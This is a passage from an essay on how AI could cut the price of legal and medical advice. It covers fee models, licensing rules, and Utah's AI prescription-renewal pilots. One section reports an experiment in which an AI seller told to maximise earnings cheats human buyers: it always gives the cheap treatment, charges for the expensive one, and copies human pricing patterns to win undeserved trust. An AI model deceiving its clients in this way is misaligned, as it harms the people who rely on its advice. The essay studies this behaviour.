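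This framing supports the forecasters in one respect, because more cases fall below the line as AI improves. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the review is worth buying only when the loss would exceed $100,000. If Richard Susskind is right that human supervisors will soon make the results worse, c becomes negative and no stake is large enough to justify the review. It therefore matters how reliable AI is today and whether clients want a review for other reasons, such as having somebody to sue.

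In principle, a company could take responsibility for its AI's advice without having a professional review it. If the AI made a serious mistake in one consultation in 1,000, at an average loss of $10,000, compensating every victim would cost $10 per consultation, so the advice would still be cheap. OpenAI's current terms instead leave most of the loss with the user.

At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Altman called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors but said he did not want to "entrust my medical fate" to it "with no human doctor in the loop", according to News Sniffer's *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear*. He also said that much of the developing world has no doctor to replace, so people there would "definitely rather have" a ChatGPT doctor than nothing, as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’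 is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*. This new use could make medical advice near-free for billions of people without reducing any doctor's fee.

### Who pays when the advice is free

A company that sold every answer at marginal cost would never recover the cost of training its models, so some customers, such as subscribers, have to pay more. A $20 monthly subscription would cover about nine consultations like the tenant's on GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 33 on GPT-6 Sol. Few people need that many, so light users' fees can cover heavy users and some who pay nothing.

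Advertisers are another source of funding. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025, discusses whether OpenAI should sell advertising. In January 2026 the company announced a test of advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT in the United States, and said it would keep them away from sensitive subjects such as health. Keeping that promise means giving up revenue, because questions about illnesses and accidents are among the ones advertisers value most. Injury lawyers, for example, will pay a great deal to reach people who have just had a car crash.

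A chatbot could also earn commissions by referring users to professionals. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Altman thought that taking money to recommend a worse hotel would destroy users' trust, but that charging every hotel the same booking fee was probably acceptable. An equal fee works less well for professional advice, because it removes the reason to prefer one lawyer over another but the chatbot still earns more by telling people that they need a lawyer. A traveller already knows that she needs a hotel, but a tenant often can't tell whether she needs a lawyer, which is the credence good problem again. Bar rules in most American states limit what lawyers may pay for referrals, and federal law makes it a crime to pay for the referral of Medicare patients, so this income may stay small in the United States.

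Khosla expects people to give companies their data as partial payment. He suggests that a user might get $600 worth of services while companies make $50 from the user's information. That $50 would pay for about 23 of the tenant's consultations. Many people would accept this trade for shopping advice but not for advice about a divorce or a diagnosis, which they would expect a lawyer or doctor to keep confidential. Khosla also imagines legal and financial advice as a government service, like roads, paid for by taxpayers.

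All of these arrangements depend on companies continuing to compete for users. Khosla thinks that no single company will control AI, because small teams can now build AI products cheaply. The analyst Dylan Patel is less sure. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) discusses how the two companies could soon control most of the world's usable computing power, since they earn more from it than their rivals and can outbid them. They could then raise prices, run more advertisements or cut back their free versions. This would most affect people who rely on free answers. It would matter less to those who compare AI with a professional, because even at ten times today's price the tenant's consultation would cost about $22, less than half the price of the ten-minute review.

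## Why cheaper expertise might not lower professional fees

Many economists doubt that a lawyer who charges $300 an hour would have to charge less if AI could answer a legal question for a couple of dollars. A fee depends on what the advice costs to produce, what clients would do without the professional, and which clients stay once they have a cheap alternative. If people with small, simple problems turn to AI and people with large, risky ones keep their lawyers, a law firm can lose work and still profit from raising its rate.

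Zhang and colleagues model this argument with three decisions: whether a person hires a lawyer, whether a company does legal work in-house, and what an expensive law firm charges when cheaper firms improve.

### When a person goes to court alone

Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time and spends effort worth $1,500 on drafting the papers. AI cuts that effort to $300. (The figures are invented.)

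Without AI, someone with a $3,000 claim would give up. Going to court without a lawyer would bring in $900 on average, too little to justify the effort, and a lawyer would charge more than the claim is worth. With AI, this person goes to court and expects to come out $600 ahead.

Without AI, someone with a $14,000 claim would hire a lawyer. A 60% chance of winning, less the lawyer's fee, is worth $3,400 on average, compared with $2,700 for going alone. With AI, going alone is worth $3,900, so the person drops the lawyer, even though this halves the chance of winning.

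In the symbols of the full-cost formula, where v is the value of the claim and (1 − a)d the drafting effort that AI leaves, a person goes to court alone when

(1 − a)d / π_S ≤ v ≤ (p − (1 − a)d) / (π_L − π_S).

A claim below the lower limit isn't worth the effort, and above the upper limit the lawyer's better odds are worth more than the extra cost.

| Value of the claim | Without AI | With AI | Effect |
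|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Gives up | Gives up | None |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | Gives up | Goes alone | New use |
| $5,000 to $11,667 | Goes alone | Goes alone | Saves $1,200 of effort |
| $11,667 to $15,667 | Hires a lawyer | Goes alone | Substitution |
| Over $15,667 | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer | None |

In this example, new use and substitution each cover a $4,000 range of claims, but only because a person alone has exactly half the lawyer's chance of winning. If people alone won 40% of the time, new use would cover $3,000 at the bottom of the range and substitution $6,000 at the top. Small claims are probably more common than large ones, so new use probably involves more people than substitution.

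A client would pay a lawyer at most the full cost of going alone, (1 − a)d + (π_L − π_S)v. The last column of the next table adds a case that Zhang and colleagues leave out, in which AI also raises the chance of success without a lawyer from 30% to 50%.

| Value of the claim | Highest fee without AI | With AI that only saves drafting | With AI that also improves the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $5,100 | $3,900 | $1,500 |
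| $20,000 | $7,500 | $6,300 | $2,300 |
| $100,000 | $31,500 | $30,300 | $10,300 |

AI that only saves drafting work lowers the highest fee by $1,200 regardless of the size of the claim, which hardly matters when $100,000 is at stake. AI that strengthens the person's case lowers it by about two-thirds or more. A model that leaves out this second effect is of little use for judging the kind of AI that Khosla and Gates have in mind.

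Zhang and colleagues also take the lawyer's fee as given. Lawyers who draft with AI have lower costs, and competition may force them to pass on the saving. In the example, a fee of $3,800 would bring back everyone who had dropped the lawyer, and an even lower fee would attract people who used to go without one.

### When a company does the work itself

A company with a steady flow of similar contracts can pay an outside firm p for each one. Or it can do the work in-house for c each, plus a fixed amount F every year to maintain the knowledge and supervise the work. In-house work is cheaper once the number of contracts a year, q, exceeds

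F / (p − c).

If the outside firm charges $1,000 a contract, the in-house cost is $400 a contract and the fixed cost is $120,000 a year, the threshold above which in-house work costs less is 200 contracts a year. Suppose AI lowers the in-house cost to $200 and the fixed cost to $100,000. The threshold falls to 125, and companies with between 125 and 200 contracts stop using the outside firm. But the outside firm has AI too, and if it cuts its price to $600, the threshold rises to 250. Companies with between 200 and 250 contracts then start sending out work they used to do themselves.

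The threshold falls only if the fixed cost shrinks by a larger percentage than the gap between the outside price and the in-house cost. In the example, the fixed cost fell by a sixth and the gap by a third, so the threshold rose. We can't tell from theory alone which way the work will move. Zhang and colleagues find no clear shift of lawyers to client companies since 2022.

AI makes routine work cheaper for large companies. A company that could do the work itself will pay an outside firm at most what each contract would cost in-house, which is the cost of handling one contract (c) plus its share of the yearly fixed cost (F/q). With AI, that maximum falls from $640 to $400 for a company with 500 contracts a year. A company with 100 contracts would still pay up to $1,200, so small businesses have less power to push the fee down and would have to rely on competition among outside firms.

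### How a firm can lose work and raise its rate

Companies that keep buying outside advice can still change firms. Zhang and colleagues compare a premium firm with a cheaper rival that is somewhat less likely to produce a satisfactory result. Clients value the premium firm's higher success rate in proportion to what is at stake. If the premium firm succeeds 97% of the time and the rival 95%, hiring the premium firm is worth an extra $2,000 on a $100,000 contract and $2 million on a $100 million takeover. Some clients will also pay more for a firm that already knows their business.

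In the model, clients let their lawyers use AI on a piece of work when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss from errors and leaks, which grows with the value at stake. If AI brings a benefit of $2,000 and a client expects to lose a thousandth of the value at stake, the client will allow AI on anything worth up to $2 million. Clients may therefore forbid AI on the matters for which they most want a premium firm. Zhang and colleagues have no data on which clients forbid it, and they present this link as something to test.

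If AI improves the rival's service for clients who allow its use, and those clients care more about price than others do, many of them will leave the premium firm. Its remaining clients will then be less sensitive to price on average.

To see what this does to the rate, consider a firm that adds $1 to its hourly price. It earns $1 more on every hour it still sells, but it loses some hours. Write λ for the share of hours it loses per extra dollar, which measures price sensitivity, and m for the mark-up, the difference between the hourly rate and what the hour costs the firm. For each hour sold, the extra dollar gains $1 and loses λm. Raising the rate pays until the two are equal, so the best mark-up is

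m = 1/λ.

When a firm charges all its clients the same rate, λ is their average sensitivity, weighted by the hours each group buys.

Suppose half of the hours go to clients who buy about 1% fewer hours if the rate rises by $10 (a sensitivity of 0.001 per dollar), and half go to clients who buy about 4% fewer (0.004). The average sensitivity is 0.0025, so the best mark-up is $400 an hour. If the price-sensitive group shrinks to a fifth of the hours, the average falls to 0.0016 and the best mark-up rises to $625. For a firm whose lawyers cost it $400 an hour, the rate rises from $800 to $1,025.

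Working through the demand equations in the paper shows what happens to the firm as a whole, starting from 100 hours.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for less price-sensitive clients | 50 | 40 |
| Hours for more price-sensitive clients | 50 | 10 |
| Mark-up per hour | $400 | $625 |
| Total mark-up earned | $40,000 | About $31,200 |

The firm sells half as many hours and earns 22% less, despite the higher rate. At the old rate it would have earned about $29,800, so the increase recovers only a small part of the loss. A premium firm that raises its rates may only be limiting its losses as its business shrinks.

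Clients as a group can pay less. If the 50 lost hours go to a rival that charges $500, the average price of the original 100 hours falls from $800 to about $760, even though the premium firm's rate has risen by 28%. Drug prices have followed a similar pattern. A 1997 study by the economists Richard Frank and David Salkever, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found some evidence that brand-name drugs became more expensive after cheap generic copies arrived, while the average price of a prescription fell.

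A firm's average rate can also rise even when no client pays more for the same work. Suppose a firm charges $1,200 an hour for takeovers and $700 for routine contracts, and splits its hours equally between them, for an average of $950. If routine contracts shrink to a fifth of its hours, the average rises to $1,100. A rising average rate is therefore weak evidence that the same work has become more expensive.

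In the model, premium firms also have less reason to adopt AI. If clients forbid AI on 80% of a firm's hours, a tool that saves $100 for each hour it is used saves the firm an average of only $20 per hour worked. The cheaper rival saves on more of its hours and also wins new clients.

### Where the pricing result fails

The premium firm's rate rises only if the departing clients are the price-sensitive ones. If instead the less sensitive clients left, and their share of the hours fell to a fifth, the average sensitivity would be 0.0034 and the best mark-up would fall from $400 to about $294. This could happen if the largest companies, with the most complicated work, built the best in-house legal departments.

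The remaining clients must also stay insensitive to price. Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, in Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *From up or out to up and out* (2026), warn that law firms moving towards more valuable work will find the Big Four accounting firms, companies' own chief lawyers and new firms built around AI already doing it. If this competition doubled the less sensitive clients' price sensitivity to 0.002, the best mark-up after the change would be about $417 instead of $625, hardly more than at the start.

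The premium firm may also use AI. If AI cut the cost of each hour for the price-sensitive clients by $100, and the two groups still bought equal hours, the best mark-up over the old cost would be $320 instead of $400. When both the premium firm and its rival adopt AI, the effects are opposed, and Zhang and colleagues do not predict which will be larger.

Zhang and colleagues also hold the rival's price and the total amount of outside work fixed. They apply the broad argument to accounting, consulting and engineering as well as law, but the formula only fits suppliers that can raise their price without losing nearly all their clients. It doesn't fit a solicitor who competes with twenty others in town for the same house purchases, or a doctor whose fee Medicare sets. It fits audit firms better, because listed companies must buy an audit and few firms can audit the largest ones.

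### When human time is the scarce part

The economist William Baumol gave an older reason why some services stay expensive while technology advances. In the 1960s he and William Bowen studied the performing arts. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did when it was written, but the players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, which take less and less labour to make. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

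The price of a professional's review of an AI draft could rise in the same way. If pay across the economy grows 3% a year faster than prices and the review still takes ten minutes, a review that costs $50 now will cost about $67 in today's money in ten years. People will also earn more, so it will be no harder to afford. The argument fails if AI shortens the review, or if professionals have no better-paid work to move to. If AI took over most tax preparation, for example, many accountants would compete for the remaining reviews, and the price might fall.

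Tasks that AI can't do also limit how far fees can fall. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, rejected Suleyman's forecast that AI would soon automate most office tasks. Business Today's *'White-collar jobs aren't going away...'* (2026) reports his view that many office jobs are "messy", so a machine that does all their automatable tasks is still far from doing the job.

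A legal job might take ten hours at $300 an hour, with seven hours spent on research and drafting and three on meeting the client, checking the papers and going to court. If AI did the research and drafting instantly and for free, the other three hours would still cost $900. The human tasks would therefore keep the fee above zero, but it would be 70% lower than the original $3,000.

The hourly rate then depends on how many more clients come. Each lawyer can now handle more than three such jobs in the time that one used to take. If the number of jobs grows by as much, lawyers stay as busy as before and have no reason to cut their rates. If it only doubles, they have spare time and will compete for work. Lawyers therefore gain when demand is so sensitive to price that the number of jobs rises by a larger factor than the price falls.

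The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. *AI in Legal Will Make America More Litigious, Not Less*, a post by the consultancy Sikich, applies the idea to law. It cites federal lawsuits under the part of the Americans with Disabilities Act that covers businesses open to the public, which grew from 2,722 in 2013 to 8,667 in 2025. This is thin evidence, since it covers one kind of lawsuit over a period that began nine years before ChatGPT, and many things besides cost affect how often people sue. Some demand also has a natural limit, since a household files one tax return a year however cheap the accountant is.

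Lawsuits are different, because one person's cheap claim makes work for someone else. The person with the $3,000 claim, who would once have given up, now takes an opponent to court, and the opponent may hire a lawyer. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists these adversarial dynamics, regulation and the need for human involvement as the obstacles between better AI and cheaper legal outcomes. When both sides can produce more arguments at little cost, the total cost of a case may not fall even though each document is cheaper.

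Professionals' pay also depends on which tasks AI automates. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, found that when automation removed the simpler tasks in an occupation, wages rose and employment fell. The reverse happened when it removed the expert tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two groups of office workers who lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks were left with harder work, which fewer people could do, and their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost tasks that had required skill, so more people could do the job, and their pay fell.

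By this reasoning, AI could raise or lower professional pay. Drafting standard clauses is simple work for a senior lawyer, and an hour of her time may be worth more if AI does the drafting. Diagnosis is expert work for a doctor. If AI does it well, a nurse could do much of the remaining work, as in the Susskinds' para-professional model, and the hourly cost would fall. But Autor and Thompson's evidence is about wages. A client's bill can shrink even as the professional's hourly pay rises, if the client buys fewer hours.

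### Garicano's case that clients will do the work themselves

Garicano doubts that AI will soon replace office workers, but he expects it to change who employs them. He presented *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization* at an economics conference in September 2026 (Brookings, 2026). According to Zhang and colleagues, he argues there that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and shift work to their clients.

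Soumaya Keynes (2026) considers whether AI could reverse the long trend towards specialisation in *Will Artificial Intelligence End Centuries of "Specialisation"?*, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic. Adam Smith observed that larger markets let people divide a job into narrower ones and produce far more. British watchmaking was one trade in 1550 and dozens of trades 200 years later, including engravers, gilders and spring makers. Garicano thinks the trend could reverse if AI makes complicated specialities so easy to use that doing the work in-house costs less than coordinating with outside experts. Keynes gives the example of an economics columnist who builds her own website instead of hiring a freelance engineer. She adds that about 17% of work-related messages to OpenAI's products concern tasks that belong to someone else's occupation.

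Specialists have an advantage partly because expertise is hard to pass on. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) describes most know-how as tacit: people learn it through repeated success and failure and can't write it down. An outside firm can spread the cost of that learning over hundreds of clients, but a company with a few contracts a year can't, which is why the fixed cost F in the company's choice is so large.

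If AI supplies the know-how, the fixed cost F could become very small. At the AI-era prices from the earlier example, $600 for an outside contract and $200 for one done in-house, cutting F from $100,000 to $1,000 a year would lower the threshold from 250 contracts a year to three. Nearly every company would do the work itself, and one with 100 contracts a year would pay an outside firm no more than $210 for each. Contracts would be cheap but not near-free, because the company would still pay its own staff to do the work.

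Some people in the trade expect such a shift. Birjandi and Zadeh (2026), in *AI Is Coming for the Economic Consulting Industry*, think AI will probably reduce demand for economists who advise on lawsuits and move some of them onto their clients' staff, though they also see possible new work for consultants. In Lawyers Weekly's *Law firms squeezed as in-house teams learn to do more with less*, a speaker says company lawyers used to ask which firm should do a piece of work, and now ask "why are we sending this out at all?"

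Zhang and colleagues' finding that lawyers have not moved to client companies is only weak evidence against Garicano, because AI may let existing in-house lawyers take on more work without any hiring. A better objection is that F covers supervision as well as know-how. A company that writes its own contracts has no outside firm to sue over a mistake, so it has to check the work carefully or bear the loss. AI that drafts well but occasionally makes serious errors would lower the cost of know-how but leave most of the cost of supervision.

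Garicano could be right about routine work without contradicting the premium-pricing result. Whether price-sensitive work goes to a cheaper firm or to the client's own staff, the premium firm keeps the less price-sensitive clients and does best by raising its rate. It would face pressure to lower that rate only if companies also took their hardest and riskiest work in-house.

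## Whether trust, liability and licensing keep a professional involved

A firm that loses its price-sensitive clients can raise its rate only if its remaining clients have a reason to stay. Many lawyers, doctors and regulators think people would keep paying a professional even if a machine gave the right answer, because they want someone who is qualified, insured and answerable for mistakes.

Doctors in Utah argued for keeping a professional involved when the state let a chatbot renew prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill needs "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because doses, side effects and other medicines change. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, compares AI with the untrained healers of the past. In a passage quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, he argues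 that standard training arose to protect patients from "unproven practitioners".

Some economists suspect that licensing serves to protect professionals' incomes. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that medical licensing limits the number of doctors and so keeps their fees up. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that American workers who needed a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers who didn't, though licensed workers may also be better at their jobs in ways the data don't capture. A 2016 study by Kleiner and colleagues, which is more relevant to AI, found that where states let nurse practitioners work without a supervising doctor, a child's routine check-up cost 3% to 16% less and infant deaths did not rise. The saving was small, perhaps because the check-up still required a paid nurse.

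If licensing keeps fees high, fees should fall soon after legislators let machines do the work. If fees are high because clients want someone to answer for mistakes, changing the law would matter much less.

### An experiment with AI sellers

A client who wants someone to take responsibility for advice may not care whether a human does. Erlei tested this with the market game for credence goods, in which the seller knows which treatment the buyer needs and the buyer can't judge it. After running the game with people in both roles, Erlei replaced the sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and told it to maximise its own earnings. The human buyers, about 200 for each version of the AI, knew the sellers were AI. They could buy from one of four sellers or buy nothing and receive 1.6.

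The table compares human sellers with an AI that had only the game's instructions. Earnings are totals for the four buyers or four sellers in a market. If all four buyers walked away, they would earn 6.4 in total.

| | No rule, human sellers | No rule, AI sellers | Liability, human sellers | Liability, AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who chose to buy | 66% | 44% | 78% | 78% |
| Buyers' earnings | 7.4 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
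| Sellers' earnings | 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 12.4 |

When no rule protected them, buyers were right to avoid the AI, because it always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Only 15% to 20% of human sellers chose to overcharge. Buyers wanted a guarantee, and once a liability rule obliged sellers to solve the problem, they went to the AI as often as to a person.

Even with the guarantee, the AI charged 8 for a cure worth 10, which left buyers hardly better off than if they had walked away. An AI that had seen records of earlier games between AIs charged 6, and buyers' earnings rose to 13.7. The sellers in each market were copies of one model, so buyers had little chance of finding a lower price, whereas real AI companies undercut one another.

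The AI also won trust it didn't deserve. In another version, buyers could see which treatment they had received, and the AI had studied 300 choices by human buyers. It copied the human habit of earning the same profit on both treatments, which suggests that a seller has no reason to cheat. Two-thirds of buyers chose the AI, as many as chose a person, but it still gave all of them the cheap treatment.

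Real liability is weaker than the rule in the game, which gave every buyer a cure without a lawsuit. A patient has to prove the doctor was at fault, and many injured patients never try. The game also had no honest errors, because every seller's diagnosis was correct. Its AI harmed buyers by cheating them, and in games between AIs it cheated even when Erlei gave it no goal.

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI, and most did. Many chose to have it pursue the largest total gain instead of their own profit. When buyers could see that choice, the market did better than the all-human one, even without liability, but the advantage vanished when they couldn't. An AI company might therefore win clients by disclosing what its system is set to pursue, but clients would need someone they trust to confirm the disclosure.

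### What patients and clients say they want

People express more attachment to human professionals in surveys than they do in the game. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. About 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, but 79% would not want a chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. ChatGPT was only weeks old at the time, so opinion may have changed since.

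People distrust AI advice partly because it is labelled as AI. In a 2024 experiment by Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde, 2,280 people read medical advice with different labels. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from an AI, or from a doctor who had used one. That is a problem for professionals who hope to charge full price for AI drafts they have checked. But *Objection Overruled!* (Eike Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) found that lay people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a chatbot's than on a lawyer's.

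No one in these studies had to pay. Someone who would rather see a doctor may still ask a chatbot when the doctor costs $150 or has no appointment for six weeks.

### What the law reserves for lawyers

Every American state forbids unlicensed people to practise law, though states define practice differently. Anyone may publish a guide to eviction, but telling a particular tenant which defence fits her eviction notice usually counts as practising law, and chatbots routinely do this. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that a program called Quicken Family Lawyer broke the Texas ban. Within months the state legislature exempted software that carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer.

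Companies that sell AI advice face two kinds of legal challenge. The first is over false advertising. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, brought a case against DoNotPay for calling its product a "robot lawyer". The commission's 2025 order required the company to pay $193,000 and stop comparing the product to a real lawyer without evidence. The case poses little risk to companies that advertise their chatbots honestly. The second challenge is broader. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. Nippon Life is the woman's opponent in that dispute and wants to recover its own legal costs. If courts accept its argument, free answers could become expensive to supply, because companies would owe money to people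 who never used their product.

A New York case about human advisers supports the rival view of licensing, because the state's ban on unlicensed practice stood in the way of free advice. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train volunteers without law degrees to help people answer debt lawsuits on the state's simple form. A federal judge protected the plan in 2022, but an appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and sent the case back to the lower court.

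England and Wales reserve much less legal work for licensed providers. The Legal Services Act 2007 restricts six activities, including conducting a lawsuit and speaking in court, and lets anyone give ordinary legal advice. A company therefore needs no licence to offer a London tenant advice from a chatbot, but it needs one to run her court case.

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield AI to help small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The firm announced prices of £2 for a polite reminder letter and £50 for documents such as a claim form. Named solicitors are accountable for the work, the firm must carry insurance, and the regulator did not let the system propose case law, which chatbots often invent. At £2 a letter, the service is already near-free even with professionals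 accountable for it, at least for one simple and repetitive kind of dispute.

Most American states forbid non-lawyers to own law firms. Arizona dropped its ban in 2021 and has since licensed more than a hundred firms with outside owners, including one owned by the accounting firm KPMG and one set up by the AI company Eudia. These firms must still employ lawyers who answer to the state. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has run a pilot program that lets approved companies provide legal services through non-lawyers or software.

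### Who may sign an audit or a tax return

Audit is the most protected work in accounting. In the United States, only a licensed accounting firm may sign an audit opinion, and a firm that audits listed companies must also register with a federal oversight board. Britain requires audits to be done by a registered auditor.

Tax work is far more open. Lawyers, certified public accountants and enrolled agents (who qualify through the Internal Revenue Service) may represent any American taxpayer before the agency. Anyone who registers for an identification number may prepare returns for money, because an appeals court ruled in 2014 that the agency had no power to license preparers. In Britain anyone may give tax advice and use the title "accountant".

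Routine tax work can therefore help separate the two explanations. Licensing can't explain why people pay for help with a simple return, since the law lets a neighbour or a program do it. If people keep paying those fees as tax software becomes excellent, trust or convenience must be the reason.

### State limits on AI in medicine and therapy

A chatbot may explain symptoms to anyone, but state law restricts treatment and the use of professional titles. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may still use AI for office work. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

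Utah permits therapy chatbots with conditions. A 2025 law, described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, requires them to disclose that they are chatbots and limits what they may do with personal information. The office can also suspend state rules for one company and one product for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees.

### An AI that renews prescriptions

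Doctronic, a company with a free health chatbot, asked Utah to suspend the rule that only licensed people may prescribe. The company and the state signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025 and opened the service in January 2026.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, and the chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If the chatbot finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

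The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, including statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances such as opioids. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the headache drug butalbital.

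Each renewal costs $4, plus the price of the medicine, according to Doctronic's *Prescription refills*. A video visit with one of the company's doctors costs $39 or the patient's insurance copayment. According to Medical Economics (2026), the company says the $4 covers identity checks and retrieving records, and it expects the price to fall. Doctronic's original proposal to the state promised patients free identity checks.

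The agreement set out three phases of review by doctors:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made the first step stricter. Each group of drugs now stays in phase 1 until the service has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move to phase 2.

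### What the first five months showed

In May 2026 Utah published results for the first five months, all from phase 1. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, 97% of the renewal recommendations had approval from at least one doctor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

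The 97% score is biased in the system's favor. Second doctors reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, not the other 91%, so their opinions could raise the score but not lower it.

The AI sent the remaining 28% of patients to a doctor. Doctors thought 31% of these referrals, or about nine of every 100 requests, were overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, a surgeon who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. The state is less eager for that change and said it welcomed the caution.

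The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a fainting spell, the reviewer would not know about it either. The state has begun an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a progress report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had heard of no serious safety incident but had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit.

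Even perfect results in phase 1 would prove little about rare harms. If doctors find no dangerous renewals among 250, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 83 (three divided by the number of cases). Many of the harms doctors worry about, such as a bleed in a patient on blood thinners, are probably much rarer than that.

The results also help to estimate what the service costs. Suppose a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, checking a renewal takes five minutes and seeing a referred patient takes ten. (These three figures are invented.) In phase 1, 100 requests would take nearly 11 hours of doctors' time, or about $16 a request. If doctors checked only a tenth of renewals, as in phase 3, the cost would fall to about $8, mostly for referrals. Even a system that referred only the patients who needed a doctor would cost about $6 a request in doctors' time, so on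 these assumptions a $4 fee would lose money. The company could keep the fee that low only if the AI referred far fewer people or if it made money elsewhere.

### The medical board's demand to stop

On April 20, 2026, Utah's medical board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the service was running, and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody reassessed them. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor still reviewed every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal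 medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The strongest medical objection is that Doctronic has records of which medicines a pharmacy has dispensed but may not have blood tests, hospital notes or a new diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that missing records matter most in long-term illness, the kind the programme treats. The office thought the risk acceptable because the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the memo lists a kidney test as relevant to the diabetes drug metformin, which is on the list.

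The office makes a better argument when it compares the AI with ordinary practice. Busy clinics often approve refills in batches with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. About 22% of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider, and without the chatbot they may run out of tablets. The memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free consultation, but not turn away those who refuse. It also proposed screening questions and regular doctor's visits for people on blood thinners.

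The dispute gave the board more influence. Its members now meet with the office in a joint working group to discuss new proposals.

### The expansion of October 2026

Until the autumn, Utah's AI systems could only renew what a doctor had already prescribed. Nolla Health's system can write the first prescription. It treats mild and moderate acne in adults, choosing from an approved set of creams and gels based on photographs and the patient's answers. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

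*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and doctors review its decisions afterwards. Later they check only a sample. By the state's account, the first stage is stricter, with two independent doctors required for each prescription. To leave that stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss none of the warning signs that should stop a prescription. The company behind the system reports more than 96% agreement in earlier cases.

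Utah approved two other programmes at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither had begun by October 8. All three programmes could eventually deliver care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Legion Health already had an agreement for refills, and Utah's large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

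These permissions are temporary. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the office can grant at most two one-year extensions. Officials are considering replacements. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, includes the idea of licensing an AI much like a physician, with a supervised "digital residency" and federal evaluation in place of medical school. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, Perrone reports, and Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies.

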